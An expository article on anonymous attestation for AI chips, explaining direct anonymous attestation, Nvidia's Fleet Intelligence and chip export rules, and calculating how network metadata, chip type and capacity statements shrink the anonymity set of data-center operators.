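# Small anonymity sets and metadata leakage in anonymous attestation of AI chips

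## Anonymous attestation: what it hides and what it leaves visible

An attestation is a signed report that a piece of hardware sends to a remote party about its identity, configuration or activity. In anonymous attestation, the signature proves that the sender belongs to a group of genuine chips without showing which chip signed. Cryptographers developed the idea for personal computers in the early 2000s. It is now relevant to AI chips, the processors that train and run large AI models, because some researchers and governments want these chips to report their location or activity, and the companies that run them often prefer to keep that information private.

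This kind of anonymity works well when many unrelated people hold the hardware, but large clusters of AI chips are at a few dozen publicly known sites, each a single data-center campus. Each cluster has an operator, the company that runs it, which may be neither the chips' owner nor the customer using them. The report travels over the operator's network. An observer who learns nothing from the signature may still learn a lot from the metadata, meaning the address the report came from, when it arrived and how many others arrived with it. There are no known measurements of how much anonymity then remains for AI chips, so most of the evidence comes from other systems.

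### One report, from challenge to check

Suppose a verifier, the party that checks attestation reports, wants to know whether a chip in a data center is running the correct firmware. The verifier sends a challenge containing a nonce, a random number used only once. The reply must include the nonce. Otherwise the operator could save a good report and resend it after changing the machine.

The hardware starts taking the measurements that a chip can later report as soon as the chip powers on. Gloria Z (2026) describes this step in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (a TEE, or trusted execution environment, is a sealed-off region of a processor). As each stage of the startup software loads, the hardware computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the software changes, and folds that hash into a special register. The register becomes a tamper-evident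 record of what loaded.

The chip then uses an attestation key to sign the measurement together with the nonce. A different secret key, fused into each chip's silicon by the manufacturer, certifies the attestation key. A chain of certificates links these keys to the vendor's root certificate. Gloria Z points out that without the chain, a verifier would know only that some key had signed some hash.

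The report then has to reach a verifier outside the building. Nvidia describes its system for this in its introduction to Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service. A small program on the server collects the evidence from the GPU (graphics processing unit, the usual kind of AI chip) and sends it over an encrypted channel to an Nvidia service. That service compares the measurements with reference values, which Nvidia produces when it builds the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail. A verifier in any such scheme also checks the certificates, the signature and the nonce.

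Anyone who holds a chip's secret key, or can certify a new one, could in principle produce valid attestation reports without a chip. This is a forgery risk rather than a privacy risk, but it makes the vendor central to any version of the scheme, anonymous or not.

### Signing for a group

With a per-chip certificate, the verifier learns exactly which chip produced a report. Two reports from the same chip carry the same certificate, so anyone who sees both can link them, and anyone who also has the vendor's sales records can trace them to the chip's first buyer.

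A group signature removes the individual certificate. Each member of the group has its own secret key, but one public key verifies all their signatures. Usually, a group manager also holds a key that can open any signature and identify the signer. Direct anonymous attestation, which Ernie Brickell, Jan Camenisch and Liqun Chen published in 2004, has no such key, so nobody can open a signature. They designed it for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip in personal computers. The industry body behind the TPM adopted the scheme, and *One TPM to Bind Them All*, by Camenisch, Chen and colleagues, reports that manufacturers had put it into millions of chips by 2017. Intel put a related scheme, EPID, into its processors and chipsets.

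A chip joins the group once. It generates a secret number, *tsk*, which never leaves the chip. The issuer, which runs the group and for an AI chip would presumably be the vendor, checks by ordinary means that the chip is genuine, then signs the secret without seeing it. This signature is the chip's membership credential. The issuer therefore knows which chips have joined, but it cannot recognise them afterwards because each report contains a freshly scrambled form of the credential.

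Signing takes both the chip and its host, the server around it. For each report there is a fresh random value $g$, and the chip computes $U = g^{tsk}$ in an arithmetic where raising to a power is easy and recovering the exponent is infeasible. The chip must now show that it knows *tsk* without giving it away:

1. It picks a random number $r$ and computes $E = g^r$.
2. A hash of $E$ and the message gives a number $c$.
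3. The chip answers with $s = r + c \cdot tsk$. Because $r$ is random and secret, $s$ alone does not give away *tsk*.

The verifier checks that $g^s = E \cdot U^c$, which holds for a real signature because $g^{r + c \cdot tsk} = g^r \cdot (g^{tsk})^c$. The host adds a proof that the issuer has signed the same *tsk* that produced $U$, and the verifier checks that proof against the group's public key. The next report uses a new $g$ and therefore a new $U$, and no feasible method is known for telling whether two $(g, U)$ pairs share an exponent.

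The guarantee is that the verifier cannot tell which member of the group made a valid signature, or whether the same member made two signatures. It covers only the signatures, and it holds even if the issuer helps the verifier.

There is one deliberate exception, because a verifier sometimes needs to know that a thousand reports came from a thousand chips and not from one. Direct anonymous attestation allows for this with a basename, a label that both sides agree on. The chip hashes the label and raises the result to the power *tsk*, so the same chip always produces the same value under the same label. *PIRANHAS*, a 2026 scheme by Hofmann, Lehwalder and colleagues for networks of small connected devices, does something similar. Each device computes a tag from the challenge, so its tags match if it answers the same challenge twice but differ between challenges.

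Their construction otherwise differs greatly from the TPM scheme. The manufacturer calculates the device's correct responses to a large set of future challenges in advance, seals them into a single signed value and stores that value on the device. To attest, the device proves that its response is among the sealed ones without revealing which signed value it holds. Producing such a proof took 305 milliseconds on a consumer laptop. A whole network of devices can merge its proofs into one, and the verifier then learns only how many devices took part. That is a very good result for household sensors, but with AI chips the number of devices may be the most revealing fact about the sender, and a verifier trying to account for computing power would insist on knowing it.

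Camenisch and colleagues set out to remove two weaknesses that matter more in a data center than on a desktop computer. The first, which other cryptographers had already pointed out, was that the TPM specification let the host give the chip any value of $g$. A compromised host could therefore give the chip the old $g$ from a stored report, get back $g^{tsk}$, and check whether it matched the old $U$. Someone who seized a server could use this to identify the reports its chip had sent over the years, provided the verifier had kept them. The second weakness came from an earlier proposal for fixing a different flaw. That fix let the chip add a random number of its own choosing to every signature, and a dishonest manufacturer could have used that number to leak the chip's identity without the host detecting it. Camenisch and colleagues designed an interface that provably removes both weaknesses,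 and the standards body had begun to adopt it when they wrote. An operator who buys chips from a rival country's vendor would still have to trust that the vendor had built that interface.

Anonymous attestation also hides a chip only among the members of its group. If a vendor set up one group per customer, the verifier could identify the customer from the public key that verifies the signature. The contents of a report can also narrow down who sent it, for instance when only one company runs a certain firmware version. A designer can avoid both problems by making the group broad and including little information in each report. These measures don't hide the sender's address, the time or the number of reports, because sending the reports reveals them. Gloria Z makes the same point about confidential computing generally, where someone who compares the timing of known requests with the traffic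 on a machine can sometimes identify its users, regardless of encryption.

### Chip, site and operator

"Anonymous" can mean that the observer does not know which chip sent a report, which campus it came from, or which company runs the cluster. Direct anonymous attestation hides which chip sent the report, but it hides the site and the operator only to the extent that no other information reveals them.

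An anonymous attestation report can hide which chip sent it while revealing the chip's site and operator. In a hypothetical example, one group key covers two million chips, spread evenly over forty campuses. From the signature alone, any of the two million could have sent the report. If the verifier learns the campus from the network address, fifty thousand chips could still have sent it, so the chip remains well hidden but the site is known. If one company runs everything on that campus, the operator is known too.

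An observer can identify the site without identifying the operator, or the operator without the site. Several companies may rent halls on one campus, so finding the campus only narrows the operator to a short list. A company with ten campuses can be easy to recognise as the sender, perhaps from its network provider, while the location stays uncertain. An observer who identifies the chip can usually find both the operator and the site quickly, because the vendor knows who bought it, unless someone has since resold or smuggled it.

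What an observer can work out depends on where it stands.

| Observer | What it sees of the report | What it can add |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | Signature, contents, time of arrival, number of reports, and the last network address before its own server | Its archive of earlier reports |
| Chip vendor | The same, if it runs the checking service; otherwise perhaps nothing | Sales and shipment records, and the list of chips that joined the group |
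| Network carrier | Both ends of the connection, and the timing and volume of encrypted traffic | Customer records that tie addresses to companies |
| Rival company | Nothing directly, short of a leak | Knowledge of the industry: who builds where, who is about to release a model |
| State | Whatever it can demand from a verifier, vendor or carrier under its jurisdiction | Export licences, permits, satellite images |

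These parties can pool their information, voluntarily or under a court order. A relay forwards reports so that the verifier does not see the sender's network address. It hides much less from the operator's own carrier, which still sees traffic leave for the relay.

### Why hide the operator, and why ask for the name

The most obvious reason for a company to attest anonymously is to protect commercial secrets. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, expect companies to resist reporting if it might expose their trade secrets. A cluster's existence is seldom secret, but a series of reports that named the company and stated how much computation the cluster had done would show rivals when a large training run began and roughly how big it was.

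O'Gara and colleagues also worry that leaks could speed up a race between developers. A company may hurry to catch up if a leak reveals a competitor's progress, or to stay ahead if it fears a leak. Governments and militaries have more to lose, since computing hardware is already a target for espionage and a new reporting channel is one more thing to attack. When states distrust each other, the verifier may well be the adversary or answer to it. Each side might let the other check that it keeps to an agreed limit (some proposals would report only totals) but still refuse to show what each of its campuses is doing.

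Physical security is a weaker reason for anonymity than it first seems, because a saboteur can find the large campuses without attestation. But the reports could reveal which of several campuses is partway through valuable work this month.

Authorities have their own reasons to want names. Under a US Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, whether exporters need a licence depends partly on whom a data center serves. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that exporters need one to send advanced chips to any data center in the world that provides more than a set amount of remote computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China and certain other countries. Nobody can apply this rule to a cluster they can't identify. Importing countries ask for names too. Malaysia's trade minister has urged Nvidia to disclose which companies buy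 its GPUs, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, on the technology site Lowyat.NET.

EPID can exclude a bad chip without identifying it. The issuer puts one of the chip's signatures on a list, and every chip must from then on prove that it did not make any signature on the list. This excludes the chip but does not tell an inspector where it is. Gloria Z offers a rough calculation for a data center of 10,000 GPUs, each doing $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the operator diverts 1 per cent of that capacity to undeclared work, it reaches $10^{24}$ operations, the strict threshold in one draft treaty, in about 100 days. An authority that received only anonymous reports and found the total 1 per cent short would know that someone was cheating but not where to look.

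If a group signature has an opening key, reports would normally stay anonymous, but a court or joint commission could identify the signer of a report on good evidence. Operators would have to trust whoever held the key, and states that distrust each other would probably struggle to agree on a holder. O'Gara and colleagues recall the Clipper chip of the 1990s, which the US National Security Agency built so that government agencies could listen in on calls once they had established their authority to do so. Privacy objections and flaws in the technology kept it from wide use.

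### Practice at the end of 2026

Nvidia's attestation identifies the device. Nvidia says that the GPU signs its measurements with certificates on the device, and that the integrity checks run daily or on demand. Nvidia also runs the checking service, so it is both vendor and verifier. Besides attestations, it receives data on power, temperature, utilisation and faults, which the program on the server streams to it. Customers can also group their machines by physical location. Nvidia says it gathers "anonymous signals" about faults across all installations, but "anonymous" here refers to how it handles the data, not to anonymous signatures.

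Until recently this was optional. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US neoclouds (specialist cloud companies that rent out AI chips) to use Fleet Intelligence. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that Nvidia presents the tool as a secure way to verify the location and identity of customers' products for US export compliance. By Nvidia's count, it covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far. Nvidia will also continue to inspect customers' sites after delivery. The system estimates location from server data and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026).

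Much about the requirement is still unsettled. Nvidia has not said when it begins, which chips it covers, what happens to a company that declines, or whether the US export-control bureau will get the data outside audits, as Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes. The question about chips is not a small one. Fleet Intelligence monitors three generations of Nvidia hardware but supports attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Operators of the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100, could install the tool and send monitoring data without the signed evidence. (The H100 does have an attestation system of its own for confidential computing, and that too starts from a per-chip identity.)

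Some in the industry seem willing to give up anonymity in exchange for access to GPUs. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a US server company with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his firm would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs.

Congress is moving in the same direction. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would direct the Commerce Department to require that exported advanced AI chips have some means of detecting diversion. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. It gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement, and it allows a "chip security mechanism" to be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who writes as a lay reader of the bill, objects that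 operators can prepare for periodic audits and argues that inspections should be random.

Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarizes the options as inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. "Company attestations" here would be statements by a firm, not reports signed by hardware. The article also reports a claim by Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that Nvidia's staff privately told him they could build the tracking. An industry association that Nvidia belongs to had called the mandates potentially infeasible. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

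The act is not yet law. The reporter Maggie Eastland wrote in early December that Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose consent it needed, had agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Her sources expected the final text within days and said the measures had changed very little. Both chambers still had to pass the package, as they have every year for half a century.

An anonymous scheme probably would not easily satisfy such a law. The committee's text requires reliable verification of whether "the product" has gone astray, but a missing report in an anonymous total shows only that a chip is gone, not which one. A per-chip certificate identifies the chip directly, and Nvidia has one in production.

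Anonymous attestation for AI chips is a proposal, and no AI accelerator is known to ship with it. Nvidia's public documentation is fuller than most on this point, so a smaller vendor's feature could have escaped notice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) counts privacy-preserving verification among the mechanisms that international proposals depend on but that do not yet exist in a form fit for governance. The signatures are the easier part, since engineers have two decades of experience with them in TPMs. But a TPM's report could come from almost anyone, because TPMs are in homes and offices all over the world. An AI chip would send the same kind of signature from one of a few dozen addresses, so the address could narrow down who owns the chip.

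## How few sites could have sent a report

A report's anonymity set is the group of candidates who could have sent it, as far as an observer can tell. The cryptographer David Chaum introduced the idea in 1988 for a system called a dining cryptographers' network. Its members share secret keys in pairs, and each publishes a number. The numbers add up to a message, but nobody can see which member sent it. *Towards an Information Theoretic Metric for Anonymity* (Serjantov and Danezis, 2002) explains that Chaum measured the sender's anonymity by counting the members who could have sent the message, as judged by someone who watches the whole network and has corrupted part of it. The count can range from everyone in the network down to one member, who then has no anonymity.

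*A terminology for talking about privacy by data minimization* (Pfitzmann and Hansen, 2010) later included the set in its definition of anonymity, "the state of being not identifiable within a set of subjects". An early version of the terminology also described anonymity as stronger when the set is larger and its members are more equally likely to have sent the message. With AI chips, the members of the set can be chips, sites or operators, and a report may have a million candidate chips but only one candidate operator.

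### Why the size of the set can mislead

Counting the candidates works well in Chaum's network because an attack can only split the members into smaller groups, and everyone within a group remains equally likely to be the sender. In most other systems, some candidates are much likelier than others. Serjantov and Danezis illustrate this with a pool mix, a server that forwards messages in random order and always holds some back. Suppose the mix holds ten messages. Each time ten more arrive, it keeps ten of the twenty at random and sends on the rest. A message that leaves the mix could have been there since the first round, so if every message has a different sender, the anonymity set after a thousand rounds has 10,001 members. (The extra one is the mix itself, which fills the pool with dummy messages at the start.) But the message has a one in two chance of having arrived in the latest round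 and a one in four chance of having arrived in the round before, so most of the 10,001 members are very unlikely to have sent it.

Serjantov and Danezis therefore proposed to measure anonymity by Shannon entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in information theory. Díaz, Seys and colleagues (2002), in *Towards measuring anonymity*, independently proposed the same thing. The observer gives each candidate $i$ a probability $p_i$ of being the sender, and the entropy is

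$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

$H$, measured in bits, is the average amount of further information the observer needs to identify the sender. If $n$ candidates are equally likely, $H = \log_2 n$, so doubling $n$ adds one bit. If the observer is certain who the sender is, $H$ is zero.

Serjantov and Danezis call $H$ itself the "effective size" of the set. The quantity $2^H$ is easier to picture, because it is the number of equally likely candidates that would leave the observer just as uncertain. For the pool mix above, $H$ is 5.3 bits, so $2^H$ gives an effective anonymity set of 40 senders.

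But entropy is an average, so it can be high even when one site is easy to guess. If one site has a probability of one half and a thousand others share the other half equally, $H$ is almost 6 bits and the effective set has 63 members, yet an observer who names the first site will be right half the time. According to Lantern's summary of their paper, Pfitzmann and Hansen warned that a system can have strong overall anonymity and still leave such "likely suspects" exposed. So it helps to give, alongside the entropy, the largest $p_i$, which is the probability that the observer's best single guess is right.

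Neither number is enough alone. Michael Reiter and Aviel Rubin had earlier measured anonymity as $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability that the attacker assigns to a user. Díaz and colleagues objected that a candidate with less than an even chance can still stand out if all the others are very unlikely. They preferred to divide the entropy $H$ by its maximum, $\log_2 N$ for $N$ candidates, which gives a degree of anonymity between 0 and 1. They tentatively suggested that a system should reach 0.8, which for two candidates corresponds to probabilities of 25 and 75 per cent.

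That scale is useful for comparing designs but a poor guide when the set is small. Two equally likely senders get a perfect score of 1, as Díaz and colleagues point out in a footnote, although an operator would not be reassured to learn that only one other operator could have sent its report.

### The sites on record

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks large AI data centers through satellite images, permits and company statements, listed 99 of them on 30 November 2026. The list had 75 entries in early August, 86 in mid-September and 96 on 27 November. Some of the listed sites are still under construction and can't send a report yet.

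Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that the list covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity on 3 December, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79. Epoch's September estimate was 44 per cent. The list had gained thirteen sites since then, but its coverage rose by only two points, perhaps because the world's total was growing too.

The listed sites also differ a lot in size. The largest, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, can supply its computing hardware with 1,246 megawatts, about 8 per cent of the 15.7 gigawatts for all 99. If a site's chance of having sent a report were proportional to its power capacity, the effective anonymity set would be fewer than 74 sites. It would be 74 if the 94 sites below the five largest were all the same size, but their sizes vary.

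Epoch AI's list mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024. It also has a size threshold of roughly 100 megawatts at full build-out, according to Epoch's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), with a lower threshold outside the United States to balance the coverage. Even so, most entries are American. China is probably the largest gap. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) ranked China second, with 15 per cent of the performance of the systems in its database, against 75 per cent for the United States. Epoch does list some Chinese sites, including a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 81,000 H100-equivalents.

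An unlisted site still adds to the anonymity set if the observer knows that such sites exist. An observer who relied on Epoch's list alone would be overconfident about which site sent a report. But a state with its own satellites, or a vendor with sales records, may know of many sites that Epoch has missed, and the gaps in a public list give no protection against those observers.

Ownership is more concentrated than the list of sites suggests. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. (Epoch's newsletter gave "about two-thirds", so the figure depends on the method or the date.) For a rough upper bound, we can generously assume that the five split their share equally and that another hundred companies split the remaining 29 per cent equally. If every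 unit of capacity is equally likely to have produced a report, $H$ is 4.4 bits and the effective set is 22 owners. Any less equal split among the same 105 companies would make the set smaller.

These shares show who owns the chips, not who uses them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own hardly any of the chips they use. Epoch says that even after a thorough analysis of a site, it sometimes cannot tell who uses it, because rental deals are often secret. An observer who traces a report to an Oracle or Amazon campus may not know who was using the chips. The users of the best-known campuses are public, however, and Epoch calls two of the largest "OpenAI Stargate Abilene" and "Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle".

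### Five large sites

In a simple example, the observer knows only that a report came from one of the five largest sites. Epoch measures capacity in H100-equivalents. It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100 and multiplies the result by the number of chips. If the number of reports is proportional to capacity, the probability that a report came from a given site is that site's share of the five sites' total capacity of 4.85 million H100-equivalents.

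| Site | Owner | Capacity (thousand H100-equivalents) | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 1,475 | 30.4% |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 1,019 | 21.0% |
| New Carlisle | Amazon | 818 | 16.9% |
| Prometheus | Meta | 770 | 15.9% |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 769 | 15.9% |

Each site contributes $-p \log_2 p$ to the entropy:

$$H = 0.522 + 0.473 + 0.433 + 0.421 + 0.421 = 2.27 \text{ bits}$$

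The effective anonymity set is $2^{2.27}$, or about 4.8 sites. The best single guess, Colossus 2, is right 30 per cent of the time. On the scale that Díaz and colleagues prefer, the five sites score 0.98, far above the suggested minimum of 0.8. Although there are only five sites, the score is high because they are similar in size.

All five sites have different owners, so correctly guessing the site also identifies the owner. Anonymity is slightly weaker if the observer owns one of the five, because Díaz and colleagues exclude anyone the attacker controls from the anonymity set. SpaceXAI, for example, would recognize its own reports and have four candidates for any other report, with an effective set size of just under 4.

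Epoch's capacities are estimates, and they change. On 27 November its page listed Colossus 2 at only 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and ranked Google's Pryor campus fifth, with Meta's Prometheus outside the top five. Those figures give an effective set size of 4.9 and a best guess that is right 26 per cent of the time. Epoch says that its power estimates, from which it usually derives capacity, are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80 per cent of the time. If Colossus 2 alone were off by that factor, the effective size would be between 4.6 and 5.0, and the best guess would be right between 24 and 38 per cent of the time. The effective size therefore hardly depends on the exact capacities, though the accuracy of the best guess depends on them rather more.

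The assumption that reports are proportional to capacity is less certain, because chips send the reports, while H100-equivalents measure computing power. Globaia (2026), a website that republishes Epoch's data, lists an Alibaba site at Zhangbei in northern China with about 213,000 Nvidia H20s, a weaker chip designed to stay within US export controls. Together they equal only 32,000 H100-equivalents. A site in Melbourne has 18,400 much newer chips, which equal 46,000 H100-equivalents. Melbourne has more capacity, but if every chip sent one report a day, Zhangbei would send more than eleven times as many reports. If each site instead sent one combined report, this difference would disappear. A report would then be equally likely to come from any of the five large sites, and identifying which one sent it would take 2.32 bits of information.

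### A million chips and one company

The same formula gives very different answers depending on what the observer is trying to identify.

| What the observer knows | Entropy | Effective set | Best guess right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million equally likely chips, one operator; the observer wants the operator | 0 bits | 1 | 100% |
| One of the five largest sites, weighted by capacity | 2.27 bits | 4.8 | 30% |
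| One of 86 equally likely sites (Epoch's September count) | 6.4 bits | 86 | 1.2% |
| One of 99 equally likely sites (November) | 6.6 bits | 99 | 1% |
| A million equally likely chips; the observer wants the chip | 19.9 bits | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

The first and last rows can describe the same report. If all million chips that could have signed it belong to one company, their probabilities add up to 1, so the verifier knows the company from the start, however well the signature hides the chip. Serjantov and Danezis mention a similar problem with messages, where counting how many others a message has mixed with isn't enough to measure its anonymity, since those others might all have come from a single known sender.

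Entropy splits neatly into the part that protects the operator and the part that protects only the chip:

$$H(\text{chip}) = H(\text{operator}) + H(\text{chip, once the operator is known})$$

If each H100-equivalent counts as one chip and each site has one operator, a report from the five large sites is equally likely to have come from any of 4.85 million chips, which is 22.2 bits of uncertainty. Only 2.3 of those bits concern which site and operator sent the report. The other 19.9 concern which of the operator's chips sent it, which a rival company has little reason to care about. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim that each report is anonymous among almost five million chips, even when only a handful of operators could have sent it.

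If each of those sites doubled its number of chips, the chip would gain one bit of anonymity, but the operator would gain none because each operator's share of the chips would stay the same. The operator's anonymity can increase only if there are more operators or their shares become more even.

### Candidates that the contents rule out

The figures so far hold only if the report itself contains nothing that helps the observer narrow down the candidates. But a verifier asks for attestation to learn something, and whatever it learns will be true of some candidates and false of others. Because the report is signed, an observer can rely on this information more than on a rumour.

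When candidates are equally likely, a statement that is true of a fraction $f$ of them removes $\log_2(1/f)$ bits of uncertainty, so rarer properties reveal more. If every unit of computing power is equally likely to be the source and the shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* still roughly hold, naming the United States in a report reveals 0.4 bits about the sender, and naming China reveals 2.7 bits. Naming a country with 1 per cent of the world's capacity would reveal 6.6 bits, as much as identifying one site among 99 equally likely ones.

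A more precise location reduces anonymity further. Epoch covers 15 sites in Texas, so a report that named Texas would leave 3.9 of the original 6.6 bits. Nebraska has four sites on the list, which leaves 2 bits and a one in four chance of guessing correctly. But a location does not always identify the company. Epoch came across new Amazon and Microsoft sites while studying Meta's Prometheus in a business park in New Albany, Ohio.

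Rules on large AI clusters are likely to require statements about capacity, and the wording of those statements strongly affects how many sites could have sent a report. Only two sites on Epoch's list, Colossus 2 and Abilene, have more than a million H100-equivalents. If a report truthfully stated that its cluster was above that line, a guess at Colossus 2 would be right 59 per cent of the time. With the line at 1.2 million, only Colossus 2 would be left. A report that its cluster was below a million would rule out the same two sites and leave 97. Operators can therefore prove that they comply with a cap while losing little anonymity, but an operator that has to declare itself above a threshold loses most of its anonymity.

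The type of chip can identify the owner. Google fills its data centers with its own TPUs, and Amazon deploys its own Trainium chips, while Meta, SpaceXAI and Microsoft mostly use Nvidia's. Among the five largest sites, a report from a Trainium chip would point to New Carlisle. The signature alone might reveal the vendor, since each vendor would presumably have its own group key. Chip type identifies the owner less reliably when vendors sell to other companies. Epoch notes that Anthropic planned to buy a large number of TPUs in 2026, which would mean that a report from a TPU could come from at least one owner besides Google.

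Chip type can also reveal the country. Epoch infers that Chinese companies received the great majority of H20s, H800s and AMD MI308Xs, all designed with US export controls in mind, and the great majority of Huawei's Ascend chips. It also says that most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China. A report that omitted the country but named an H20 would therefore very probably reveal that the chip was in China. An observer who assumed that an export-controlled Nvidia chip was outside China could be wrong, because some are smuggled in, and Epoch's estimates for China exclude smuggled chips.

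Firmware is a less stable clue. If a company that owns ten of 99 sites installs an update a week before everyone else, any report with the new version number that week must have come from one of its ten sites. Once the others have updated, the version number no longer helps identify the source of new reports. But a verifier that keeps old reports can still trace those from the first week to that company.

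Diaz, Troncoso and Danezis (2007), in *Does Additional Information Always Reduce Anonymity?*, showed that additional information on average reduces an observer's uncertainty, measured as entropy $H$, but can increase it in a particular case. Say an observer is 90 per cent sure that a report came from one site and divides the remaining 10 per cent equally among eight others, so $H$ is 0.8 bits. If the observer then learns that the report came from a type of chip that the other eight sites have and the first does not, those eight become equally likely and $H$ rises to 3 bits. An operator can't rely on this, since it happens only when the observer suspected the wrong site.

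### Small clusters and new sites

This picture may be too bleak because it concentrates on the largest sites, and small clusters are far more numerous. Epoch keeps a separate database of more than 500 GPU clusters and supercomputers, and its *Methodology* says that data centers below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant share of the world's capacity. One small site on Epoch's main list, an xAI cluster in a shared building in Atlanta, has about 11,500 H100-equivalents, less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2.

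Adding such clusters would help a good deal. If the five largest sites were grouped with 500 small clusters of 10,000 H100-equivalents each, the small clusters together would have slightly more capacity than the five large sites. $H$ would rise from 2.27 to 6.7 bits, and the effective set from 4.8 to about 100. But the best guess would still be Colossus 2, and it would be right 15 per cent of the time.

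The operator of a small cluster would be much harder to identify, as one of 500 near-identical candidates, each with about a 0.1 per cent chance of having sent the report. Large operators benefit from the small ones only if the small ones report at all. A scheme to check on very large training runs gains little by collecting reports from clusters too small to carry one out. If it does collect them, a statement about capacity again distinguishes large clusters from small ones.

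The other reason for optimism is that new sites are coming. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips at a data center it is building in Inner Mongolia, according to Bloomberg, as summarised by TechNode (2026). The site would be one more possible source of a report from a Huawei chip, but it would not help hide operators of Nvidia chips, whose reports verify under a different key. If the report named the chip model, the new site would not help hide Huawei's existing campus in the same region either, since Epoch believes the campus uses the older 910B and 910C.

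Capacity can also grow without adding any anonymity. Epoch finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. The five largest sites that it expects by 2028 range from 1,531 to 2,263 megawatts. If each site sent reports in proportion to its power, those five would have an effective size of just under 5, and an observer's best guess would be right 25 per cent of the time, about the same as for the five largest sites now. To gain anonymity, operators need many more sites of similar size. Going from 99 equally likely sites to a million would take more than thirteen doublings. Even then, new campuses hide a company only if other companies build them. If Microsoft opens another campus, an observer has one more site to consider but the same number of companies.

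## Network addresses and delays

A report reaches the verifier over the internet in packets that each carry an IP address for replies. The verifier therefore has this address before it checks any signature, and the address alone may identify the operator.

### From an address to a company

Five regional registries hand out blocks of internet addresses and publish the name of each holder, so anyone can look up who holds an address. Large companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft also run their own networks, which are identified by numbers that other networks use to route traffic to them. A report sent directly from a Meta address almost certainly came from Meta.

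The campus is harder to find, because a registry entry often gives only a head office. The verifier can trace the route back towards the sender, and the routers along it often have names that include a city or an airport code. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also publish their clouds' IP addresses by region so that customers can set up firewalls.

An address reveals less when several parties share a network. If the cluster is in a rented hall, the address may identify the cloud company rather than the tenant. An operator that borrows addresses from its carrier may appear under the carrier's name, although the carrier knows which customer has which address. If a company sends the traffic from all its campuses through one corporate gateway, the verifier can identify the operator but not the campus.

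The connection reveals more than an address. Before connecting, the cluster's server looks up the verifier's network name, and whoever runs the lookup service sees the request. The server then opens an encrypted channel by listing the encryption methods it supports, in an order that depends on its software. In *The Privacy Pass Architecture*, Davidson, Iyengar and Wood (2024) mention this kind of fingerprint as a small feature that can distinguish users even when they share a service that hides their addresses. The fingerprint reveals less if every operator runs the same reporting program than if each company modifies it.

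*Oblivious HTTP*, by Thomson and Wood, points out that a server can also link all the requests that share a connection. If a cluster sends a thousand unlinkable signatures over one connection, the verifier can tell that they came from the same place.

### Side connections

The server that sends an anonymous report also makes other connections, and some of them include identifying information. With per-chip certificates, someone has to ask the vendor whether a certificate is still valid. If the operator's server asks, the vendor sees the operator's network address along with the certificate's serial number. If the verifier asks, the vendor learns which chip the verifier has just heard from.

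An anonymous scheme has no individual certificates to look up, but it may have a list of excluded chips, as EPID does. Each cluster needs a current copy of the list. If it downloads the list from the vendor, the vendor learns the network address of a site with genuine chips. The operator can avoid this by getting the list from the verifier along with the challenge.

Telemetry is more revealing because it is continuous and customers sign up for it by name. Since customers of Nvidia's monitoring program can group their machines by location, Nvidia could build a directory that matches network addresses to customers and sites. If a separate verifier received an anonymous report from one of those addresses, Nvidia could probably name the sender. Nvidia said it would make the program open source. Operators could then check what the program sends, but not what Nvidia does with their network addresses.

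### Location from delay

A verifier can also estimate how far away the sender is by timing its reply. Light in glass fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives $t$ milliseconds after the challenge left, the signal had at most $t/2$ milliseconds for each direction, so the distance $d$ in kilometres satisfies

$$d \le 200 \times \frac{t}{2} = 100\,t$$

A round trip of 10 ms therefore puts the sender within 1,000 km. The true distance is usually much smaller, because cables follow roads and coastlines, routers hold packets in queues, and the chip needs time to answer. All of these lengthen the delay and none can shorten it. (The bound does assume fibre. Radio signals travel through air about one and a half times as fast, so a sender with a chain of microwave links could be up to 1,500 km away.)

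If the chip itself must sign the nonce, an operator can't make it seem closer than it is, so a short delay can prove that the chip is near a server. A long delay can't prove that the chip is far away, because the operator can hold back the reply.

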